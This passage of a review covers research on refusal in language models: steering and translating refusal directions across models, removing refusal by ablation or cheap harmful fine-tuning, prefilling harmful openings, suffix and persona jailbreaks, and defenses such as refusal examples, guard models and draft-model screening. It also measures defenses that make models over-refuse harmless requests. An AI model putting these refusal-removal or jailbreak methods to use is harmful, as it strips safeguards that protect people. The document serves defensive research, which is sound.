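Newer and larger models were easier to steer. This makes it easier for a developer to strengthen refusal, but also easier for anyone to weaken it once the weights are released. The researchers expect the method to work on any open model, but according to UC San Diego, they could not test it on closed models such as Claude.

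Other work complicates the finding about size. *Endogenous Steering Resistance*, from the AI company AE Studio, describes models that acknowledged the mistake and returned to the question while researchers were steering them off topic. Larger models did this more often, though AE Studio calls the evidence preliminary because it tested few models. McKenzie, Pepper and Servaes (2026) add in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* that they tested only harmless distractions, such as steering a model toward body positions during a math question, so the results don't show whether a large model would also resist steering toward harmful answers. The two findings are compatible, since a model could respond strongly to steering and still sometimes correct its answer.

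No single steering method suits every model. *SteeringControl* (2025) compared five popular methods on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and found that success depended on the combination of method, model and behavior. Poor combinations also changed behaviors the researchers had not meant to change.

### Several directions that all produce refusal

A model might refuse a request that is dangerous, that is too vague to answer, or that assumes the model has a body. Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, using Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Some pairs were almost perpendicular. Directions for dangerous or offensive requests were more similar to each other than to those for vague or impossible requests.

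The researchers then steered the models on a test set of 200 prompts, half of which each model had refused beforehand. On Gemma, adding any one of the 11 directions raised refusal to at least 92% on harmful prompts and at least 93% on harmless ones, so the steered model was safe mainly because it refused almost everything. The directions differed more in the wording of the refusals. One produced complaints about not understanding, while another produced statements emphasizing that the model was not human. Most directions had a similar effect on the other two models, but the one for incomplete requests raised refusal to only 65% on Llama and did not raise it on Qwen.

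Removing directions had much less uniform effects. The table shows what share of the harmful prompts that a model normally refused no longer drew a refusal:

| Model | One of the 11 directions removed | A direction computed from all 11 kinds removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% to 14.1% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.1% to 39.1% | 69.5% |
| Qwen-7B | 0.9% to 73.5% | 87.1% |

This suggests that a model has several routes to refusal that have much in common. To look for what they share, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a representation into features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active across many kinds of refusal, while others were specific to one kind, such as the legal disclaimers a model gives when someone asks for professional advice.

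Refusal was easier to turn on than off in these models. Nearly any of the directions could cause a refusal, but removing one usually left the others in place. Interventions on a model's internals therefore don't always favor the attacker. However, steering with these directions made the models refuse nearly all requests, which limits its use to a defender who needs them to refuse only the right ones.

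### Translating a direction into another model

To carry a direction from one model to another, researchers can learn a map between their representations. They give both models the same prompts and record the pairs of representations. Then they look for a matrix A and a vector b such that, for every prompt,

(representation in target model) ≈ (representation in source model) × A + b

This is ordinary linear regression with many outputs. The usual version, ridge regression, adds a penalty that keeps the entries of A small. The map can connect representations of different lengths, and the prompts need no labels because the regression pairs two representations of the same prompt.

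In the earlier example of two networks whose coordinates differ by a quarter turn, the change (−3, 0) made the first network mistake a cat for a dog but did nothing when copied into the second. The correct map between the networks turns this change into (0, 3). Adding that to the second network's representation of the cat, (5, −2), gives (5, 1), which scores −1, so the second network also mistakes the cat for a dog.

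If the score measured refusal, a defender could use the same map, because the map does not depend on whether a change is protective. Adding (3, 0) in the first network raises its score from 2 to 5. The map turns this change into (0, −3), which also raises the second network's score from 2 to 5.

Real models do not compute identical functions, and an exact map between them may not exist. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested how well approximate maps work. They used 11 open models from five families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. These models form 110 ordered pairs of source and target.

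For each source, they computed a refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They translated it into each target and added it there while the target answered 64 harmless prompts. They report the result as recovery:

recovery = (refusals with the translated direction − refusals without steering) / (refusals with the target's own direction − refusals without steering)

Recovery is 50% if a target refuses no harmless prompts without steering, 80% with its own direction and 40% with the translated one. The refusal results cover 10 targets and 100 pairs because Mistral-7B, which refused only 9% of harmful prompts at baseline, was unsuitable as a target.

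The choice of prompts for fitting the map made an enormous difference. The table also gives results for removing the refusal direction, which used nine targets, and for a direction that helps a model choose correct answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions:

| Prompts used to fit the map | Adding refusal | Removing refusal | Choosing correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math word problems only | 2% | 4% | 15% |
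| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 71% | 77% |
| The same questions, plus similar prompts to the direction's own, from other collections | 88% | 78% | 82% |
| The same questions, plus prompts of the direction's own kind | 102% | 82% | 98% |
| Control: a random direction, translated with the ordinary-question map | 0% | 2% | −3% |

For refusal, the extra prompts were harmful and harmless instructions. With only 16 of each, recovery still averaged 102%, meaning that the translated direction caused slightly more refusals than the target's own direction. Of 500 runs, 97% recovered at least 80%, although the worst recovered only 44%.

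The controls matter because a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model. Random directions recovered at most 1% of the refusals, so the effect must have depended on something specific to the translated directions. Fewer than one steered answer in 200 was gibberish.

Refusal seems harder to remove than to add with a translated direction, and much of that gap comes from the procedure. The researchers added the direction at one layer but removed it at every layer, using the same translation map throughout. When they fitted a separate map for each layer, removal recovered 101% of the effect of the target model's own directions.

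The models' sizes and families made little difference once the map had the right prompts. A direction from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters recovered 101% on one with 70 billion, and the reverse recovered 96%. Recovery averaged 102% both within and between families.

### Why the prompts matter so much

Armstrong and colleagues attribute these results to coverage, meaning that a map can translate a direction only if its training prompts vary along that direction. Suppose the source model's representations of those prompts vary in their first number but never in their second. The regression then has no data on what the second number corresponds to in the target, so the penalty sets the entries in A for that number to zero. As a result, the map sends any direction that lies entirely along the second number to zero.

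Coverage can also be partial. In the simple case where the prompts vary independently along each axis, ridge regression preserves a fraction

v / (v + λ)

of the direction's component along an axis. Here v is the amount of variation along that axis and λ is the size of the penalty. Take the direction (3, 4), with λ = 1, v = 9 along the first axis and no variation along the second. The regression preserves 90% of the first component and none of the second, leaving (2.7, 0). The coverage score c is the length of what remains divided by the original length, so c = 2.7/5 = 0.54. Adding prompts with v = 9 along the second axis leaves (2.7, 3.6) and raises c to 0.9.

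If the two models really do correspond linearly on these prompts, then the angle θ between the average translated direction and the target's own satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ × √(1 − c²)

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. For refusal, coverage was 0.88 with ordinary questions and 0.995 with the added instructions. At κ = 1, the first figure allows an angle of up to 28 degrees and the second only 6. The bound is looser for pairs with a larger κ.

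The score predicted success fairly well. Refusal runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, while those with coverage below 0.8 recovered 4%. The formula uses only the source model's representations, so a developer could check coverage before trying a direction on the target. The developer could not use it to tell which source model would work best with a given set of prompts.

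Coverage can be poor even where one would expect it to be good. The ordinary questions used to fit the map included 600 from ARC, a collection of science questions, yet the map recovered only 16% of a correctness direction's benefit on ARC. The direction works on a question followed by a possible answer, while the map was fitted only on questions. This matters for carrying defenses between models because attackers deliberately look for unusual inputs, and a map fitted on plain harmful requests might cover heavily disguised ones poorly.

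The experiment is also weaker evidence of saved work than the 102% figure might suggest. The map requires choosing 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, and the same prompts are enough to find the target's own refusal direction, which recovered 97%. The researchers acknowledge this and treat the result as evidence that models share a mechanism, not as a way to build a defense with less work.

Translation saves work for concepts that are harder to label. A correctness direction translated with unlabeled ARC questions and answers worked about as well as one built from 25 labeled questions in the target model. A detector of positive and negative reviews, translated with 10 unlabeled reviews, was 9 points more accurate than one built from 10 labeled reviews. Many safety detectors are probably more like these tools than like a refusal direction, because experts have to label examples of deception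 or subtle misuse of biology.

### Refusal in other architectures

All 11 of those models are transformers, which use attention to let each token draw on earlier ones. State-space models such as Mamba instead keep a summary of the text and update it with each token. If refusal depended on attention, a refusal direction from a transformer would have no counterpart in a state-space model.

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, found that it does have one. Their main targets were Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model; RWKV-6, which uses another kind of recurrence; and Zamba2, a hybrid of state-space layers and attention. The sources were transformers, mainly Llama-3.1-8B.

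A flexible map might assemble the target's own refusal direction out of the training prompts, even if the source had nothing equivalent. The researchers therefore also tested maps that could only rotate or reflect the source's representations, without stretching them. They trained a detector of harmful prompts on a transformer and used one of these maps to transfer it to Falcon-Mamba. On prompts matched for wording and structure, it separated harmful from harmless ones perfectly (AUROC 1.00), as did a detector trained on Falcon-Mamba itself.

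Two perfect scores are hard to compare, so the researchers also held out the hardest category of harm. The translated detector then scored 0.75 and the target's own scored 0.78, which suggests that the same cases are difficult for both. When the researchers fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, pairing a source representation of one prompt with a target representation of another, the translated detector scored just 0.33. The translation therefore depended on pairing representations of the same prompt.

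To test causation, they removed the translated refusal direction from each target and measured how many harmful prompts drew an unsafe answer. In every case in this table, the direction came from Llama:

| Target, and where the direction was removed | Nothing removed | Translated direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6 | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
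| Zamba2, state-space layers | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention layers | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

The result for Falcon-Mamba is strong because removing its own refusal direction gave almost the same figure, 41.5%. The evidence from RWKV-6 is weaker because even a random direction undid many of its refusals. In Zamba2, the direction mattered mainly in the state-space layers, and the small effect in the attention layers could be due to chance.

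The translated detector had an advantage when labels were scarce. Bosco and Srinivasan gave it and a detector built from scratch the same 4 to 64 labeled prompts from Falcon-Mamba, then tested both on a category of harm that neither had seen in the target. At a 5% false alarm rate, the translated detector caught 74.2% of harmful prompts and the new one caught 62.8%. The advantage disappeared on familiar kinds of harm. The comparison is slightly unfair to the new detector because the translated one also benefited from plentiful labels in the source model, but translation is meant to reuse those labels.

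This is one of the clearest examples of a defense that benefits from another model. But the result covers only one pair of models, and the detector still misses about a quarter of harmful prompts. The tests also used fixed sets of prompts, so they don't show how well the detector would work against someone trying to evade it.

### Where to read the signal

Developers have to redo some of the work for each architecture. Bosco and Srinivasan got usable refusal directions by reading each layer's output before the model adds it to the residual stream. That output comes from attention in a transformer and from the state-space block in Falcon-Mamba. A developer has to find the right place in each new type of model, then choose which layers to steer and how strongly, because settings copied from another model can fail.

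Where researchers add the direction seems to matter much less than where they read it from. On Falcon-Mamba, a direction read from the fresh output lowered one jailbreak's success rate to 6%, whether researchers added it there or in the residual stream. A direction read from the residual stream and added at the same strength left the success rate at 100%, though many of those "successes" were repetitive nonsense that the automated judge counted as compliance.

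Directions read from the residual stream can work. Armstrong and colleagues read all their directions from it and got coherent answers, and Bosco and Srinivasan found a narrow range of low strengths at which such a direction could defend a model without breaking it. Perhaps the difference between the residual stream and other choices is how much room for error each leaves.

They used their findings to build a gate, which checks each prompt with a detector and, if it finds harm, adds the refusal direction throughout the answer. They fitted the detector and direction to each model separately, so the results show that the procedure generalizes but don't show that a single gate would work on every model. The gate cut the success rate of the same type of jailbreak from 98% to 5% on Falcon-Mamba and from 98% to 14% on Mistral, a transformer, but only from 47.5% to 27.5% on RWKV-6. It was also less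 effective against persona jailbreaks, whose success rate on Falcon-Mamba fell from 81.5% to 30%.

Bosco and Srinivasan admit that the steering adds no protection of its own, because a trivial rule that returns a fixed refusal whenever the same detector fires works just as well. The detector makes the gate selective. In one test on Falcon-Mamba, adding the steering direction to every prompt made the model refuse 86% of harmless prompts, compared with 12% when the gate was used. On a second, less familiar set of harmless prompts, the gate refused 46.3% and the fixed rule 47.5%, rates that would annoy many users.

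The detector's resistance to attack also varied between architectures. When the researchers developed jailbreaks to get past it on Falcon-Mamba, it still flagged all 100 prompts, and 1% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 15% without the gate. The same kind of attack weakened the detector on a transformer. A procedure that works on several architectures can therefore give quite different protection on each.

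### Results that don't fit as neatly

Some attempts to move directions between models have failed. Armstrong and colleagues describe an experiment by Syed (2026), who used ridge regression to translate a direction for misaligned behavior across four model families. The translated direction changed the target models' behavior, but random directions used as controls changed it about as much.

Poor coverage might explain why the translated direction had no special effect, but it doesn't explain why random directions had such a large one. Misalignment may also be a less unified concept than refusal, or easier to disturb by accident. We can't tell which explanation is right from one failure, but it is a reason not to assume that every safety-related direction will transfer between models as well as refusal does.

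Evidence about distant pairs of models is mixed too. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, fitted maps between seven small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each target layer could draw on several source layers, since two models may develop the same concept at different depths. Maps to or from Gemma were consistently less accurate than the rest. The experiment included only one Gemma model, so the lower accuracy could be specific to that model rather than typical of cross-family maps.

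The maps still transferred steering directions and detectors between models, and worked better than earlier methods that match layers one to one. But the translated hallucination detectors were not very accurate, with average AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.69. Sudakov and colleagues fitted their maps on about a thousand general conversations. If the coverage explanation is right, fitting them on prompts closer to each detector's task should improve the results.

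Safety directions from language models can also work in image and video generators. In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 pairs of image descriptions that were identical except for one unsafe detail. They computed safety directions in Llama, Mistral and Qwen language models by averaging the difference between the safe and unsafe versions, then translated these directions into four image generators and a video generator. The translated directions reduced unsafe output about as well as directions computed in the generators, with similar image quality.

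Transferring a direction from a language model to an image generator is a slightly smaller step than it sounds. Image generators have a text encoder that processes the prompt, and the researchers steered that encoder in at least some of these systems. Two of the image generators use Qwen models as text encoders, so transferring a direction to them from a Qwen language model is a transfer between related models.

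Poppi and colleagues fitted their maps on harmless prompts alone, whereas Armstrong and colleagues recovered only about half of the refusal steering effect without harmful prompts. The choice of harmless material may explain the difference. Poppi and colleagues used a broad mixture of prompts and image captions, which resemble the descriptions behind their safety directions, but ordinary questions are much less like the instructions behind a refusal direction. If this explanation is right, developers may sometimes be able to carry a safeguard to a new model without showing that model anything harmful, provided they choose the harmless material well.

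### Is refusal specific to each model?

Each model represents refusal with different numbers, but what those numbers represent seems largely shared. A refusal direction that is useless when copied from one model to another can work almost perfectly once it is translated, and in Falcon-Mamba a rotation is enough to translate it. This would be hard to explain if every model learned to refuse in its own way.

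The models in these experiments may be more alike than models in general. They are all open, and most have 9 billion parameters or fewer. Developers probably trained them on overlapping text and similar examples of refusal. The experiments can't show whether all models that learn to refuse represent refusal this way, or only those with this common background. The largest closed systems remain untested because outsiders can't see their activations.

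Attacks and defenses can use the same direction, since removing it weakens refusal and adding it strengthens refusal. A good map carries either change to another model with nearly its full effect. These results therefore don't support the strong form of the claim that attacks generalize more readily than defenses.

Methods that read or steer activations favor defense when a model is closed, because only the developer can use them. Anyone can use them on an open model, so an attacker can weaken whatever the defender has strengthened. Translating a refusal direction from another model adds little to that danger, because a person who can run the target model and see its activations can find its refusal direction directly.

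A translated direction also doesn't count as transfer in the strict sense, because it doesn't work unchanged. Each new pair of models needs a map, and fitting one requires access to both models. By contrast, an attacker can paste a jailbreak into a system without ever having seen its internals. In a fair comparison, where an attack on internals goes through the same map as the translated defense, the two work about equally well.

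Transferring a direction between models is easier than using it to defend one. Armstrong and colleagues tested whether translated directions could make models refuse harmless prompts, which is a good test of whether the models share a mechanism but not of whether it stops jailbreaks. A useful defense also has to leave harmless requests alone and recognize harmful ones in forms its designers didn't expect. The detector transferred from Llama to Falcon-Mamba comes closest to this standard but still falls well short.

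## Experiments on moving defenses from one model to another

Steering is still mainly a research tool. Developers usually protect models by fine-tuning their weights for safety, adding safety instructions and examples to their prompts, or running separate guard models. The argument about rotated networks implies that fine-tuning should transfer poorly between models, while prompts and guard models should transfer well. Experimental results are mostly consistent with this, although a defense that transfers well isn't always worth using.

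### Why nobody can simply copy safety fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and subtraction isolates the change:

change = (weights after fine-tuning) − (weights before fine-tuning)

A task vector is the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. Researchers can add it to another copy of the original model, or add several together to combine skills. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) notes that this works only among models that started from the same pretrained weights.

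*Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) tested copying weight changes between two image models with identical architectures but different pretraining data. The target model averaged 60.3% accuracy on eight tasks before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning it on each task added 32.0 percentage points, while copying the weight changes from fine-tuning the other model added 0.3.

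The copied changes contained useful information in the wrong coordinates. A layer's weights turn one list of numbers into another, so Rinaldi and colleagues fitted two rotations per layer by showing both models the same images. R_in turns the source's inputs to the layer into the target's, and R_out does the same for its outputs. The translated change is then

change for target = R_out × (change for source) × R_inᵀ

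Read from right to left, the formula uses R_inᵀ to rotate the target's input into the source's coordinates, applies the source's change, and uses R_out to rotate the result back. When the rotations were fitted with 20 images per class, the translated changes added 15.2 points, almost half the gain from fine-tuning. The experiments used tasks such as recognizing digits and traffic signs, so the result doesn't show that refusal would transfer this way.

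In one experiment, a safety change made for one model helped another without any translation. Abu Shairah and colleagues swapped safety vectors between two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, whose representations have the same length. Each model became safer with the other's vector, which helped the smaller model more than its own did. If the two models' coordinates were unrelated, the swap would have had almost no effect, so they probably line up in part, perhaps because the same developer trained both.

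Weight changes transfer much better among descendants of a single model. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) built a reusable safety adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to an existing model. They weakened a safe model slightly, then trained the adapter to make the weakened copy imitate the original. They kept only the layers that responded most to harmful requests. They then attached the adapter to versions of the model that had learned other tasks, and adjusted one number per layer to set its strength.

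Across five models and four tasks, ordinary fine-tuning raised the average attack success rate on harmful requests from 32.2% to 39.9%. The adapter lowered it to 28.4%, and accuracy on the tasks stayed at about 90%. The adjustment hardly mattered. On one test with Qwen2.5-7B, the adapter cut the attack success rate from 49.6% to 36.0% without the adjustment and to 34.6% with it. The defense is stored in weights and transfers almost unchanged, but only among models with compatible architectures. Wang and colleagues had to build a new adapter for each of the five models, and the benefit ranged from 4.4 points on Llama-3-8B to 21.5 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

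### How little training undoes it

Wang and colleagues were repairing a problem that Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) demonstrated in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service removed most of its refusals and cost less than $0.20. The model then complied with nearly any harmful request, including kinds that were not in the examples. Ten other examples that trained the model to put obedience first, without any openly harmful content, had much the same effect. Both methods also worked on Llama-2. Even popular, harmless training sets weakened the two models' refusals, though less.

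This attack is also a training procedure that the attacker has to repeat on each model. The attacker's and defender's procedures both carry over to new models, but developers use thousands or millions of examples to build refusals that ten examples can remove. The attack does require access to the model's weights or to a fine-tuning service, which most attackers of closed models don't have.

Harmless fine-tuning also weakens refusals in models newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2, as Wang and colleagues' figures show. *RefusalGuard* (2026) attributes the damage to drift, in which fine-tuning gradually moves and distorts the representations that support refusal. Its method limits how much those representations change while the model learns a new task. On Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, this kept attack success rates close to those of the original models.

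### The first few words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, proposed a reason why refusals are so fragile. The probability that a model writes a particular harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(its opening) × P(the rest, given that opening)

Safety training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by reducing only the probability of its opening. Suppose training cuts that probability to 0.1% but leaves the probability of the rest, given that opening, at 90%. The model then gives the harmful answer only 0.09% of the time. But if an attacker gets the model past the opening, the probability rises to 90%.

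Qi and colleagues found that safety-trained Llama-2 and Gemma models differed from their untrained versions mainly in the first few tokens of an answer. A Llama-2 model without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When the researchers made its answers begin with a short refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. When they made the safety-trained version begin with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time.

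Fine-tuning attacks exploit the same weakness. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, and the model's behavior changed most in the first few tokens.

This may also help explain why jailbreaks transfer. Many automated searches for suffixes optimize only for an agreeable opening, so if developers have all trained their models to refuse in the same shallow way, the searches can exploit the same weakness in each. If so, transfer results partly from a common training practice that developers could change.

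Qi and colleagues tried to do so with 256 training examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. The table gives attack success rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Attack | Original model | After the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Suffix developed on the model | 36.5% | 18.4% |
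| Varying the settings for random sampling | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model remained about as useful as before, but harmful fine-tuning could still break it. To address this, Qi and colleagues designed a training method that penalizes changes to the first five tokens. After Llama-2 was fine-tuned on harmful examples, the attack success rate was 4.6% with the penalty and 88.9% without it. A company that runs a fine-tuning service could impose such a method on its customers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can ignore it.

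Later work suggests that this shallowness persists but isn't inevitable. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes it to the fact that the rest of a refusal is easy to predict once it has begun, so training has little left to correct in the later tokens. The paper also argues that deeper refusals won't fully solve the problem, because harmful text that appears partway through an answer can also lead the model to respond unsafely.

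Models may already have much of what a deeper defense needs. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signal of harm lasts far into a harmful answer. The signal is hard to detect from the answer's own tokens but becomes clear when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn.

Different training can also extend the effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents training examples in stages. Averaged across three models, this suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. *ShallowDefend*, from October 2026, still describes the safety training of current models as shallow. Its method trains a model to assess a request before committing to an answer, which spreads the effect of training over the whole assessment.

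A developer can repeat all these procedures on any language model, using the same training examples or the same written principles about what to refuse. The principles can guide the people or models that produce the examples. Each new model still needs its own tests, and the result may not be as good as the last one.

### A defense-transfer test on 82 models

Helm and colleagues came closest to directly testing whether defenses transfer. Their May 2026 study covers 82 models from 24 providers, ranging from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The defense is an example of one harmful request and one refusal, placed before the user's prompt.

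The researchers collected 220 such examples and chose 23 development models. They tried every example on every development model, against 99 attacks, and for each model kept the example that lowered the attack success rate the most. They then tested the chosen examples on other models, using 550 attacks. The main analysis covers 51 target models, none of which were used to choose the examples.

To decide which development model's example to give a target, Helm and colleagues made a map of how similarly the models behave. They gave all the models the same prompts and used a separate program to turn each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. If d₁ is the distance between two models' average answers to the first prompt, d₂ the distance for the second, and so on for m prompts, the distance between the models is

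√((d₁² + d₂² + … + d_m²) / m)

Two models whose answers differ by 3 on one prompt and by 4 on another are about 3.5 apart. The researchers used these distances to place each model on a map with a few dimensions, much as one could map cities from the distances between them. Under their transfer rule, each target gets the example chosen for the nearest development model.

The benefit of a transferred defense shrank steadily as the distance between the models grew. An alternative to using the nearest model is to borrow examples from another model by the same provider, which was possible for 30 of the targets. For those targets, same-provider examples lowered the attack success rate by 28.6 percentage points, while the nearest model's examples lowered it by 32.7 points.

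Those figures come from a judge that searches for refusal phrases. Helm and colleagues also used a language model to judge whether the answer gave substantive help. By that measure, the reductions were 21.2 and 22.1 points, so the map's advantage shrank to 0.9 points. The advantage was still statistically significant, but few developers would notice it.

The experiment also compared the map with much simpler methods. Under the first judge, an example picked at random protected these 30 targets about as well as one chosen for another model from the same provider. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a refusal example in the prompt, not from tuning the example.

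Fifteen targets received every development model's example, which allowed a fuller comparison. The table shows how many points each method took off the attack success rate:

| Choice of refusal example | Refusal-phrase judge | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| From the nearest of 23 development models | 27.6 | 15.0 |
| From the nearest of 3 development models | 25.8 | 14.9 |
| The same example for every target, the best one in hindsight | 28.2 | 15.0 |

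Three well-chosen development models gave 93% of the benefit of using all 23 under one judge and 99% under the other. Helm and colleagues take this as evidence that the population has about three broad styles of behavior. A separate cluster analysis also found three groups, though one contained 67 of the 82 models.

In the last row, which matters more for the question of universality, a single piece of text did as well on these 15 models as a system for matching defenses to targets. One example was also the best choice for about 40% of target models. The comparison slightly overstates the single text's performance, because nobody would have known in advance which example to pick. Still, this looks a lot like a universal defense, the counterpart of the one prompt that jailbreaks many models.

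The examples also made models refuse harmless requests. With their own chosen examples, the development models complied with harmless prompts less often, falling from 73% to 41% according to the first judge and from 68% to 47% according to the second. For attacks that had not influenced the choice of example, the drop in successful attacks was only about as large as the rise in refusals of harmless requests. The defense that transferred so well may have been little more than a general reluctance to answer. The three ways of choosing a source model didn't differ in this respect, so the problem comes from the type of defense, not the map.

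The map may be more useful for deciding which models need protection. Using each model's answers to 50 of the 2,622 prompts, a method that combined the map with the model's own results identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with an average precision of 0.94 out of 1. Harmless prompts worked about as well as a typical category of harmful ones for drawing the map, much as they did for Angell and colleagues' measure of similarity.

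Helm and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 versions of one small Gemma model that differed only in their system prompts. The attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80% depending on the prompt. Transferred examples beat random ones on 91% of targets, but choosing the nearest development version gained only about one point over choosing one at random. Almost half of the development versions had picked the same example anyway.

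The study has some large gaps. The researchers used a fixed collection of attacks, so they didn't test the refusal examples against adaptive ones. They also didn't test defenses in weights or activations, or any other prompt-level defense. And because they never tuned a defense on the target models, the results don't show how much less protection an example gives when it was tuned on a different model.

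### When the same defense works on only one model

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, draw a more pessimistic conclusion about portability. They tested jailbreaks on seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then tried four simple defenses on two of them. The table gives attack success rates from 20 prompts per model:

| Defense | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
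|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 45% |
| Blocking suspicious keywords and patterns | 35% | 25% |
| Safety reminder in the system prompt | 10% | 5% |
| Paraphrasing the user's prompt | 60% | 5% |
| Blocking prompts with unusual text | 50% | 45% |

Paraphrasing almost eliminated successful attacks on Llama but seemed to make Mistral slightly more vulnerable. Successful attacks on Mistral rose only from 10 to 12, which could easily be due to chance. The gap between the two models after paraphrasing, with 12 successes on Mistral and 1 on Llama, is much less likely to be.

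The apparent benefit of paraphrasing for Llama-3.1-8B could still be a measurement error. The judge for these tests looked for refusal phrases and missed those with curly apostrophes. Across the main experiment, it recorded at least 80 refusals as successful attacks, 49 of them from Llama. Llama's starting attack success rate of 45% is therefore probably too high, which would make paraphrasing look more effective than it was.

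Mistral and Llama also may not have received the same defense, since each model paraphrased its own prompts. Using one model to rewrite the prompts for both would show whether the difference comes from the rewriting or from how the models respond to it.

The safety reminder is fixed text, and it lowered both attack success rates by 40 points. That agrees with Helm and colleagues' finding that a piece of text can protect many models, but two models and 20 prompts are very weak evidence. Niloy and Rahaman also didn't measure whether the reminder made the models refuse harmless requests, which was the main problem with the refusal examples. They sensibly advise developers to test each defense on their own model before relying on it.

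### Guard models

Because a guard model sits outside the model it protects and reads only text, a developer can put the same guard in front of a new model without retraining the guard. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) used Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter guard from Meta, unchanged with Llama-3-70B, Qwen1.5-72B and Phi-3-medium. It let through 98% or 99% of harmless prompts each time.

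That consistency is less impressive for a guard that reads only the prompt, because it gives the same verdict whichever model comes next. Its false-alarm rate on a fixed set of prompts therefore can't change. How well it protects a model can still vary, because different models are vulnerable to different prompts. Llama Guard 2 caught 71.6% of one type of jailbreak developed on Llama-3-70B when it was given only the prompts. A guard can do better if it also reads the model's answer, since a confusing prompt may produce an obviously harmful reply, but then the system has to generate the whole answer before deciding whether to block it.

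A developer who reuses a guard still has to decide what it should block. A guard built for a general chatbot may block questions about poisons that a toxicology service needs to answer. Developers can put a new policy in some guards' instructions, but they have to retrain others. To train constitutional classifiers, for example, developers write rules about what is allowed and use them to generate training data.

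The threshold for blocking may need to change too. Cai and colleagues also tested a filter that blocks prompts with improbable wording, using a threshold from earlier research. The filter sometimes caught more jailbreaks than the other safeguards but blocked 12% of harmless prompts.

Even a 2% false-alarm rate can be a nuisance when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its guard catches 90% of those. It blocks 900 harmful prompts and about 20,000 harmless ones, so only about 4% of its alarms are correct. If one prompt in ten were harmful, about 83% of the same guard's alarms would be correct at the same threshold. The guard moves easily between models, but the right threshold depends on how often a service's users send harmful prompts.

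### Small models as a warning system

Cai and colleagues then used the transfer of jailbreaks as a defense. If a jailbreak developed on a large model also works on a small one, a developer can try each prompt on a small, cheap model first and check whether its reply is harmful.

The safeguard uses a draft model with 125 million or 135 million parameters to write 20 answers to the user's prompt. Llama Guard 2 checks each one. If more than 15% of the answers (at least four of the 20) are unsafe, the system refuses the request. Otherwise, it passes the prompt to the large model. The user never sees the drafts, so their quality doesn't matter.

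The small models are unreliable stand-ins for the large ones. Suffix attacks transferred to them up to 88% of the time, but jailbreaks from a second method, which produces more readable text, transferred less than 20% of the time in most pairings. The safeguard can still work because the jailbreak doesn't have to succeed every time. Harmless prompts almost never lead to unsafe drafts, so even a few unsafe drafts are suspicious.

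The version with the 125-million-parameter draft model missed 32.4% fewer jailbreaks on average than Llama Guard 2 reading only the prompt. This average combines a 57% reduction for suffix attacks with a 7.7% reduction for the more readable jailbreaks. The same version also missed 17.4% fewer jailbreaks on average than the guard that reads the large model's answer, though this figure varied widely between tests. It caught attacks in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while the guard that waits for the full answer could take several minutes.

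The safeguard passed 98% of harmless prompts, the same as the guard alone. In a separate test of different thresholds, it passed 95% at a threshold of 20%, although a higher threshold should produce fewer false alarms. The true false-alarm rate on these prompts is therefore about 2% to 5%.

The warning may not come from jailbreak transfer. One of the draft models, OPT-125M, has had no safety training, so it might also write something harmful in response to a plain harmful request. In that case, the safeguard would be detecting harmful requests that are still recognizable inside the jailbreak, rather than the jailbreak's ability to break a model. The defense would still be useful, but it wouldn't depend on shared weaknesses.

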